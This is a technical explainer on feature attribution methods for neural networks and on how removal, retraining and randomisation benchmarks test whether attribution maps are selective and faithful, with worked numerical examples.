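# Selectivity of feature attribution methods and how benchmarks test it

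## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be selective

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature a score for how much it mattered. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the voxels of a brain scan (the small cubes that make up its volume). The scores, arranged in the shape of the input, form an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which people usually view as a heatmap. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), reports that researchers have used such maps to debug models, to make COVID-19 detectors rely less on shortcuts, and to study how a molecule's structure relates to its activity.

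Uses like these depend on the map being selective, meaning that it gives high scores to the features that matter and low scores to the rest. Deng and colleagues show that nine popular methods produce widely different maps for the same photograph of a bird, which is a reason to doubt that maps are always selective.

A trained model can be written as a function $f$ that maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a number $f(x)$. For an image classifier, this number is typically the score for one class, such as "dog", before conversion to a probability, so there is a separate function for each class. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as one that takes a model, an input and a class, and returns a vector of $d$ scores, here written $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$.

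### How the common methods compute their scores

The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when only feature $i$ changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) brought gradient maps to deep image classifiers. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$.

That small change can reverse a ranking, as an example from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, makes plain. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

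$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose the person puts 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 dollars into $x_2$. The model predicts 105,000 + 10,000 = 115,000 dollars. The gradient is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, which makes $x_2$ almost ten times as important, whereas gradient times input is 105,000 for $x_1$ and 10,000 for $x_2$, which makes $x_1$ more than ten times as important.

Both rankings are correct. The gradient shows where an extra dollar would change the prediction most, while gradient times input shows where the predicted money comes from. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction for images, separating what would make a picture more or less like a car from what makes it a car.

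Gradients also fail in a way that has nothing to do with this choice. Take the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients met on a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input:

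$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line from the reference input ($t = 0$) to the actual input ($t = 1$). In the example, with $x' = 0$, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output. More generally, the scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

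Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, calculate that for the model $f = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) with the reference input (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the reference input (1, 0).

Two further methods alter the gradient to get cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad, from the paper *SmoothGrad* (2017), adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes how the gradient is calculated. A network computes gradients by passing values backward from the output, layer by layer, through units that mostly apply the function $\max(0, z)$, known as a ReLU. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016)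 describes Guided Backpropagation as setting the value to zero at every unit that had a negative activation on the way forward or receives a negative value on the way back. The values that reach the pixels are then no longer the gradient of $f$.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a late layer of a convolutional network, where each of many learned pattern detectors has its own grid of activations over the image. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per detector, adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse, with about 14 by 14 cells in the widely used networks VGG and AlexNet, so it is then stretched to the size of the image.

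Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the output $f(x)$ and passes it backward through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units below it according to their contributions, so that the total stays the same from layer to layer. There are several versions of the dividing rule, and a common one gives exactly gradient times input in a network with only ReLU nonlinearities and no bias terms.

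SHAP uses an idea from game theory, treating the features as players who join a game one at a time. It scores feature $i$ by its Shapley value, which is the change in the output when that feature joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that this is the only solution with a certain set of desirable properties within a broad class of additive methods. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of features that software has to estimate the average for anything as large as an image.

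Occlusion needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one portion of an image at a time and recorded the classifier's output. A region's score is the drop in $f$ when that region is covered. Patch size matters a good deal. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map centres on the main subject only with the larger patches.

### Three things called a baseline

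Papers on attribution use the word "baseline" for at least three different things. Sundararajan and colleagues mean the reference input $x'$, the starting point of the line in Integrated Gradients. Ancona and colleagues also use the word for the fill value, zero, that replaces a feature when occlusion removes it. When Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM outperforms baselines, they mean the methods it is compared with. All three can occur in a single experiment, such as one that uses Integrated Gradients with a black reference input, tests it by painting pixels black, and compares it with random scores.

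The choice of reference input matters because it defines what the absence of a feature means. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. If the reference input is all zeros, a blood sugar of zero gets a score of zero because $x_i - x'_i = 0$, even though that value would be fatal. For the same reason, a black reference image gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the object in the picture is black.

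Reference input and fill value can also interact. In the same article's removal tests on 1,000 images, Integrated Gradients with a blurred reference input did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Such a result may come partly from using blurring for both.

### Used by the model, or informative about the target

The word "relevant" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity matters more. A relevant feature can be one the model uses, meaning that changing the feature changes the model's output. It can also be one that is informative about the target, meaning that it is statistically dependent on the quantity the model should predict, whether or not the model uses it.

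*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a two-feature example to distinguish features that a model uses from features that are informative about the signal of interest. Let $s$ be the signal and $d$ an unrelated disturbance. One feature mixes them, $x_1 = s + d$, and the other contains only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. With $s = 3$ and $d = 5$, the inputs are 8 and 5 and the output is 3. Replacing $x_2$ with zero changes the output to 8, so the model uses $x_2$, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about $s$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The gradient is (1, −1), which gives both features the same magnitude.

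Conversely, a model can ignore an informative feature. Suppose two features are nearly identical, both are informative about the target, and training produces a model that uses only one of them. Integrated Gradients gives the other a score of exactly zero, because the method meets Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that any variable the function does not depend on receive zero attribution.

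Researchers differ on which standard a map should meet. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines a feature as important if it is statistically associated with the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such an association should be a precondition for calling any feature important. By that standard, a high score for $x_2$ is a false positive, and this fault is widespread. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) recounts that in a linear model, the scores from gradient-based methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights. A weight alone does not show whether its feature is associated with the target.

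Gevaert and colleagues instead evaluate maps by how well they describe one specific model, and treat whether features are informative in the data as a separate question. They remark that a model which uses uninformative features is overfitting, meaning it has fitted chance patterns in its training data. The model $x_1 - x_2$ is a counterexample, because it is exactly right on every input and would be worse without $x_2$.

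The better standard probably depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer who wants to know which faulty sensor would ruin a prediction needs a high score on $x_2$, but the same score would mislead a neuroscientist who wants to know where in the brain a signal is present.

### Three meanings of selective

Montavon and colleagues call an explanation selective if it gives relevance to the variables with the strongest impact on $f(x)$. To measure this, one removes features from highest score to lowest and plots how fast the output falls, which gives the deletion curve. Selectivity in this sense concerns only what the model uses, and measuring it requires no list of correct features.

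In a more literal sense, a map is selective if its scores are concentrated on the relevant features. Montavon and colleagues also use the word this way when they warn that LRP tends to spread relevance over too many units in fully connected layers and so loses selectivity. A map can do well on removal tests without being selective in this sense, because those tests use only the order of the scores. Suppose an image has three pixels and only the first affects the output. The maps (1, 0, 0) and (1.00, 0.99, 0.98) produce identical deletion curves, even though the second map scores all three pixels almost equally.

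Measuring where the scores fall requires independent knowledge of which features are relevant. For photographs, researchers have often used boxes that people drew around objects. Selvaraju and colleagues turned Grad-CAM maps into boxes on the ImageNet collection and got a localization error of 56.5 percent, against 61.1 percent for gradient maps on the same network. But the object's surroundings, which lie outside the box, may also contribute to the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection a year later with a picture of a cabbage butterfly, in which Integrated Gradients also gave high scores to the leaf. A box around the butterfly gives no way to tell whether the leaf's scores are a mistake by the method or an accurate account of the network.

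In the remaining sense, a selective method produces different maps for different output classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should mark the cat and the map for "dog" should mark the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues call such maps class-discriminative. In their example, the two Guided Backpropagation maps are nearly identical, while the Grad-CAM map for the cat leaves out the dog.

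This is a useful warning sign but not a complete test, because two different maps can both be wrong and identical maps can be correct. For example, if a model has two classes and one class's score is the negative of the other's, both scores depend on the same pixels to the same degree, so maps of the absolute gradient should be identical.

### One input or a whole dataset

The maps discussed so far each explain one input, but scientists often want a single map for a whole dataset, such as one showing which voxels matter across all the scans in a study. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) is a method for producing such a map. Averaging the individual maps can give a misleading result because positive and negative scores cancel. In the model $x_1 - x_2$, for example, gradient times input gives $x_2$ the score $-d$, where $d$ is the disturbance. If $d$ averages zero over the dataset, so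 does the score, even though the model uses $x_2$ every time. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but loses the sign.

Papers also use "local" and "global" differently. Gevaert and colleagues use "local" for a map of one input and "global" for a map of a dataset. Ancona and colleagues use "local" for the gradient and "global" for contributions measured relative to a reference input, even when both describe a single image.

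### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can check a classifier's outputs against known labels, but they usually have no such labels for attribution maps, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network depends on. Looking at the image is a poor way to find out. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of the top left corner encodes the digit. A network trained on these images reached over 99 percent accuracy. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, traces the digit neatly and looks like a good explanation, while a variant of Integrated Gradients marks the corner, which looks like a mistake. Removing the corner patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it heavily.

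In that case, somebody had planted the shortcut and knew where to check. With ordinary data, an odd-looking map may come from unusual model behavior or from a bad attribution method. If we remove pixels to find out which, the output may fall simply because the damaged image is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish these causes, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any good method should have.

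Attribution methods that satisfy the same axioms can still disagree. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy the main axioms in that paper, but for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a reference input of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result seems somewhat subjective. Such differences are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

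The difficulty would remain even with full knowledge of the model. Ancona and colleagues proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compared can give scores that add up, for every possible group of features, to the effect of removing that group. For example, if the model computes the product $x_1x_2$, then at (1, 1) setting $x_1$, $x_2$, or both to zero lowers the output by 1. To match all three removals, the two scores would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible.

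## Measuring selectivity by removing the top-ranked features

Selectivity here means what Montavon and colleagues mean by it, a deletion curve that falls early. They credit the test behind the curve to Bach, Samek and their co-workers, who introduced it for images under the name pixel flipping. It is a loop:

1. Record the current output $f(x)$.
2. Find the remaining feature with the highest score.
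3. Replace that feature with the fill value.
4. Repeat until no features remain.

A small area under the resulting curve means that the output fell early. Researchers usually average the area over many inputs.

The model $f = 3a + 2b + c$ outputs 6 at the input (1, 1, 1). With a fill value of zero, removing all three features in any order reduces the output to 0.

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area under the curve |
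|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 2.33 |
| Random, on average | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 3.00 |
| $c, b, a$ | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 3.67 |

The areas are calculated by joining the points with straight lines, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, so the best order gives (4.5 + 2 + 0.5)/3 = 2.33. We can tell that this order is good only by comparing its area with that of a random order, which is 3.

In 2018 Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised a companion measure, the insertion curve, along with their attribution method RISE. It starts from an input made entirely of fill and restores the features, highest-scored first, so a larger area under the curve is better. In the example, the best order gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 6 and an area of 3.67. For an additive model with the same fill value in both tests, the insertion and deletion areas add up to a fixed total (here 6), so the second curve is redundant.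 Neural networks are not additive, and Petsiuk and colleagues used black for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, so in practice the two measures can rank attribution methods differently.

### One name, several measurements

Several recent papers report a score called "Selectivity", but the scores are not on a common scale. Montavon and colleagues blacked out 4 by 4 pixel patches in images of handwritten digits. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses 39 by 39 pixel patches, each about 3 percent of the picture, and fills them with the image's mean. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, use the same software library, Quantus, but describe their version as perturbing pixels smoothly instead of masking them. For one variant of LRP, they report 3.19 on the network VGG16, while *Playing the Network Backward* reports 4.45 on a vision transformer, a network that processes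 an image as a sequence of patches. The difference could come from the network, the LRP settings, the patches or the fill, and it is impossible to tell which from the two scores alone.

Papers also differ in whether a higher or lower score is better. For pixel flipping, Zimmermann and Loho report the area of the drop, so higher is better, while the other paper reports the area under the curve, so lower is better. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the deletion score as a plain sum of the outputs after each removal. Under this definition, the best order in the example above scores 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 instead of 2.33.

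Comparisons within one paper are safer, especially if the paper includes a random map. In Zimmermann and Loho's results for VGG16, where lower is better, their own method SplitCAM scores 2.727 and a random map scores 3.570. Integrated Gradients scores 4.838, Occlusion 5.214 and Grad-CAM++, a successor of Grad-CAM, 5.955. Taken at face value, these scores mean that three established methods are worse at finding important features than a random map.

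The result for Occlusion is particularly odd, because the method's own scores come from a removal test and should do well here. Part of the reason could be that the experiment on VGG16 used the absolute values of those scores, which treats evidence against the class the same as evidence for it. But the experiment on a second network, ResNet18, kept the signs, and Occlusion still did worse than random (5.300 against 4.071). The test is probably measuring something besides the loss of evidence.

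### Removal adds something as well

Concluding from a small area that a map is selective assumes that removal only deletes information. But a black square also adds a new pattern with four sharp edges, and the network has probably never seen a photograph full of such squares. Montavon and colleagues already warned that the result depends on how features are removed, and advised keeping the altered image as close as possible to natural data.

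Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found photographs for which removing random pixels changed the predictions of both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, even though most of the content was still visible. This happened whether they deleted the pixels, blurred them or replaced them with the mean colour. In their comparison of attribution methods, tests that deleted pixels were poor at separating real maps from random ones on all four networks, and tests that used the mean colour were poor at it on all the convolutional networks.

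On the convolutional networks, the conventional tests all ranked SmoothGrad first. Cohen and colleagues suspect this is because its high scores are scattered over the image, so removal leaves many small holes. The same effect might explain why a random map beat Grad-CAM++ on VGG16, since its holes are also scattered, while those left by Grad-CAM++ tend to form a block.

To fix this, they repaint the top-ranked patches with the image generator Stable Diffusion, prompted with the name of the classifier's second-ranked class. A map gets credit only if the prediction changes to that class. Its score also depends on whether the new map for that class highlights the repainted area or areas that already supported the class. This version separated real maps from random ones, and its rankings matched people's preferences more closely in a user study.

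That agreement is weak evidence, because people can prefer a map that has nothing to do with the network, such as the edge detector's tracing of a digit in the previous section. Replacing an animal with another one is also different from removing it. Cohen and colleagues stopped at 50 percent of the image because beyond that the generator often just added another object. Picard and colleagues describe another problem with generators that match the fill to the rest of the image. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, and the map correctly marks the snow, the generator will replace snow with snow. The network can still use the snow to recognise the husky, so the correct map gets a bad score.

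### Features that act together

Removing features one after another works well when each contributes separately to the output, as in $3a + 2b + c$. But if a classifier outputs 1 whenever it finds a dog, and the photograph shows two dogs, either dog alone is enough. Removing the first doesn't change the output, which drops only when the second is removed too.

Let the dogs be features $a$ and $b$, and let $c$ be an irrelevant feature. If a map ranks them $a, b, c$, the deletion area is 0.50, and if it wrongly puts $c$ ahead of $b$, the area rises to 0.83. The insertion area is 0.83 in both cases, because restoring $a$ alone brings the output back to 1. When the model needs both $a$ and $b$, deletion gives 0.17 for both rankings, while insertion gives 0.50 for the correct one and 0.17 for the other. This is a good reason to report both curves.

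Sometimes no single ranking is best for every number of features kept. Consider a model that outputs the larger of $ab$ and $0.6c$, again with all features equal to 1. The best single feature to keep is $c$, which gives 0.6, but the best two are $a$ and $b$, which give 1 and exclude $c$. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) define monotonicity as the condition that the best set of each size contains the best set of every smaller size. They concede that this is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but point out that anyone who explains an output with a single map implicitly assumes it.

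### How the fill value picks the winner

The fill value also affects which map scores best. Picard and colleagues show this even for a linear model with weights $w_i$. Setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so any method that ranks features by $w_i x_i$ gets the smallest deletion area. These methods include gradient times input, Occlusion, RISE, and Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero.

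They then perturb features by adding random noise between 0 and 1, and state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal, but the reverse of the gradient's order gives the smallest area. The noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so in $3a + 2b + c$ perturbing $a$ first raises the output from 6 to 7.5 on average, while perturbing $c$ first raises it only to 6.5. The gradient's order is optimal if the noise lowers the features on average. In both cases the best order depends only on the weights and no longer on the inputs, so the main conclusion stands.

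In the investment example from the previous section, the choice of fill determines whether gradient times input or the gradient scores better. The model was $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in $x_1$ and 1,000 in $x_2$. If removal means setting an investment to zero, removing $x_1$ first cuts the prediction from 115,000 to 10,000 dollars, and gradient times input has the right order. If removal means withdrawing one dollar, removing $x_2$ first cuts the prediction by 10 dollars instead of 1.05, and the gradient has the right order. In any linear model, replacing $x_i$ with a constant fill value $r_i$ lowers the prediction by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is exactly the Integrated Gradients score with $r$ as the reference input. Using the same values for the fill and the reference input therefore guarantees Integrated Gradients the best possible score in a linear model.

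For deep networks, Picard and colleagues had to rely on experiments. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using the ResNet50 classifier and fills that included noise, constant colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill, and deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer.

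Insertion rankings on ResNet50 were much steadier across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations, but this was because a high insertion score depends largely on how the network handles unusual images. Insertion begins with an image that consists only of fill. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each image was for the network by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for the nearest training image. About 80 percent of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, but the ranking of 12 methods by this difference still varied across ten fills.

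None of the standard fills was both free of information and typical of the network's inputs. Fills that removed more information also produced less typical images. Most fills still carried information, since the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the fill.

Picard and colleagues propose making a separate fill for each network. They optimise an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible, while holding the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset average. This fill removes more information than the standard fills do for a given degree of strangeness, though they acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best such image. Rankings made with this fill may still be untrustworthy, because an image that produces no activations as a whole may produce some when pieces of it sit among real pixels. A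 better fill also does not by itself show that the highest-scoring map is correct.

*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) uses another fill that depends on the model. It replaces removed features with values from an adversarial copy of the input, in which every feature has moved slightly in a direction that increases the classifier's error. In all six comparisons, which covered images, audio and EEG recordings of brain activity, the method that scored best with this fill differed from the one that scored best with zeros.

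A likely reason is that, in the linear model, an adversary who may shift each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ can lower the output by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ through feature $i$, so the ideal map for this test is the absolute gradient. In all five comparisons on audio and EEG, a plain, smoothed or squared version of the gradient won with the adversarial fill. When removed features were set to zero instead, Integrated Gradients won three of the five.

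Reversing a random order gives another random order, so a random map has the same expected curve whether the test removes its highest-scored or lowest-scored features first, whatever fill replaces them. Hsieh and colleagues cite the near match between these two curves as part of their argument that their fill is less biased. But comparing the curves only detects measurement noise and cannot show whether the fill damages images in some other way.

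### Retraining after removal

Another way to address the problem of unfamiliar images is to train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach as ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scored 10 to 90 percent of pixels with the mean colour, and trained a ResNet50 from scratch on the altered images. If the maps had found important pixels, the retrained network's accuracy should fall further than after random removal.

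A network retrained on ImageNet with a random 90 percent of the pixels removed from each image still reached about 63.5 percent accuracy, compared with 76.7 percent with intact images. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which use the mean square and the variance of many noisy gradient maps, clearly beat it.

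The retrained network is not the one that the maps explain, so this result is weaker evidence against them than it seems. In the earlier case of two nearly identical features, where the model uses only one, a map that gives all the credit to that feature is right. But once that feature is removed from the whole dataset, a new network learns to use the other, accuracy stays the same, and the map looks no better than chance. ROAR therefore measures whether the removed features carried information about the target that the remaining ones lack, not whether the original model used them. Photographs are highly redundant, as the 63.5 percent shows, so Integrated Gradients may have failed this test while describing the original network correctly.

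Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map marks a bird precisely, painting those pixels grey leaves a grey silhouette of a bird, and the network can learn to recognise birds by their silhouettes. A more exact map leaves a clearer silhouette, so accuracy falls less.

DiffROAR, which Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) introduced in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compares two retrained networks. One is trained on images that keep only the top-ranked pixels, and the other on images that keep only the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, so a random map scores zero on average. On four image collections, the gradients of ordinary networks often scored near or below zero, while those of networks trained to resist adversarial changes scored above zero. Both sets of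 images have the same number of filled pixels, so some of the damage from filling cancels out. But the positions of the kept pixels can still leak the class. If a map highlighted the left edge of every cat picture and the right edge of every dog picture, a network could tell the classes apart by position alone.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and proposed ROAD, short for "remove and debias". It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area hard to detect. ROAD tests the original network without retraining it. This saves up to 99 percent of the computation and avoids the objection about redundant features, at least in the form that applies to ROAR.

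ROAD's fill may leave some of the evidence in place, because neighbouring pixels often predict the missing one well. Hsieh and colleagues raise this objection and compared an extended version of ROAD's interpolated fill with zeros and with their own adversarial fill. For each of 48 combinations of data, model and feature type, they ranked the attribution methods twice, once by removing the highest-scored features first and once by removing the lowest-scored first, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Agreement was highest with the adversarial fill in 30 combinations, the interpolated fill in 10 and zeros in 8. They caution that a fill can produce consistent rankings because it leaves information behind.

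### Optimising the curves directly

Researchers have long used removal tests to tune the methods they later test. Montavon and colleagues recommended pixel flipping for choosing among the rules of LRP. *Playing the Network Backward* evaluates 2,021 settings of various methods on 50 validation images, then picks two settings per method, one for how well its map matches object outlines and one for its removal scores. For the paper's own method on the vision transformer, the pixel-flipping area over the first fifth of the curve was 7.48 with one setting and 6.78 with the other, where lower is better. The difference of 0.70 is more than three times the gap between the two best methods in the main comparison, which scored 6.43 and 6.64.

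Møller and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good insertion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network that turns the classifier's internal activations into a map. At each training step they draw a random number $k$, keep the $k$ top-ranked pixels, and fill the rest with black, blur or noise. They then adjust the second network so that the classifier gives a higher probability to its original prediction. Every value of $k$ is equally likely, so over many steps this maximises the area under the insertion curve. Choosing the top $k$ pixels is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation to compute gradients.

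They trained on 10,000 images and tested on 1,000 others, with four classifiers. The insertion area minus the deletion area averaged 0.494 for Ra-NEM, 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. Ra-NEM had the best score on three of the classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. It took 0.004 seconds on average, compared with 12.8 for RISE.

The size of Ra-NEM's lead depended on the fill. On ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, it led RISE by 0.199 with zeros and by 0.063 with blur. The order of the three methods did not change, which Møller and colleagues take as a sign of stability, but there are far fewer chances for a reversal among three methods than among the 12 or more that Picard and colleagues compared.

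These results weaken the curves as evidence about maps in general. Ra-NEM's training and the main test both used black and blurred fills, so its high score mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. The training objective does not distinguish a map that finds the evidence behind the original prediction from one that finds pixels whose removal happens to confuse the classifier. Cohen and colleagues found that even random masks can change predictions, and an optimiser can search for such masks far more efficiently. Møller and colleagues also measured how much of an image they had to remove to change the prediction on ResNet50, which was 16.8 percent for Ra-NEM and 24.2 percent for RISE. That test has the same weakness because it also replaces pixels with zeros.

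Optimised maps are useful in evaluation because they show how good a score is possible. On ConvNeXt with a zero fill, Integrated Gradients scored 0.191, while Ra-NEM's 0.466 shows that a much higher score is achievable. To find out whether the higher-scoring map also describes more accurately what the classifier does with the intact image, researchers need evidence that was not used in the training, such as tests with other kinds of fill or data in which they have planted the relevant features.

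## Randomisation tests: does the map depend on the model, the labels and the class?

In a removal test, researchers alter the image and record the model's output. A randomisation test alters the model instead, so they don't have to choose a fill value. If a map explains what a trained network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should produce a different map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests, one with random weights and one with shuffled labels.

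### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test begins with a map from the trained network. The experimenter replaces the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, then computes the map again and compares it with the original. The experimenter repeats these steps on each lower layer in turn until the whole network is random. In a variant, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

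The label test compares the maps of two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it predicted more than 95 percent of the shuffled training labels correctly. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones.

The weight test covered Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. Both tests covered two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothes. Four measures compared the maps:

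- the Spearman rank correlation of the scores, which shows whether two maps put the pixels in the same order;
- the same correlation after dropping the signs of the scores;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, the variation and the pattern of two maps in small windows;
- the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

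The last two measures were used only for the ImageNet maps. Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. Gradient maps compared with random noise scored within 0.002 of zero.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. On a child's X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one were almost indistinguishable.

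Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) correct that last result in *When Explanations Lie*. They report that a bug in the original code kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers changed. The claim that this method ignores all of a network's weights is therefore too strong, although in their own experiments its maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the measures gave different results. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised, and SSIM, HOG and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

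For example, suppose white strokes cover 20 percent of a black picture, and two maps are made by multiplying each pixel by a random weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The weights for the two maps are independent, but both maps are zero on the background and nonzero on the strokes. Their expected rank correlation is therefore about 0.98 when absolute values are compared, although it is zero when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that the structure of the input dominates such products, especially when most of the input is zero.

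Integrated Gradients therefore passes or fails depending on whether the map keeps the signs of the attributions, as Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in a 2018 reply. Dropping the signs discards much of the information that depends on the weights. Still, a heatmap of magnitudes shows the digit or the bird whether or not the network has learned anything.

### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, for the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. The most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also failed the randomisation tests. Edges tend to outline the object, so a viewer who expects the network to recognise the object can easily mistake them for an explanation.

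To see where the edges come from, they analysed a network with a single layer. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel $p$ away from the border feeds nine units, the one at its own position and the eight around it. Let $a_q$ be 1 if unit $q$ is active and 0 if it is not, and let $w_{qp}$ be the filter weight that unit $q$ gives to pixel $p$. The gradient for the pixel is

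$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q} a_q\,w_{qp}$$

so it depends only on which of the nine units are active. In a uniform area they are all active or all inactive, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient.

The same thing happens in one dimension. Suppose a row of eight pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and a filter has the arbitrary weights −2, −1, 2. In the flat stretches the filter gives −1 or −5, so the units are inactive. Only the two units next to the step are active, with values of 7 and 3. The gradients for the eight pixels are 0, 0, −2, −3, 1, 2, 0, 0, which are nonzero only around the step.

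Not every filter does this. With the weights 1, 1, 1, all the units are active and the gradient is the same everywhere except at the ends of the row. Even in the first example, the gradient is correct, because small changes to the other four pixels leave the output unchanged. A map that looks like the output of an edge detector can therefore accurately describe the network. The resemblance is a reason to test a method, but only a map that stays the same when the model changes is evidence against it.

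### Does a faithful map have to change?

The weight test assumes that a faithful map must depend on the weights, that randomising the weights removes what the network has learned, and that the similarity measure detects the resulting change in the map. If all three assumptions hold, a map that stays the same after randomisation is not faithful.

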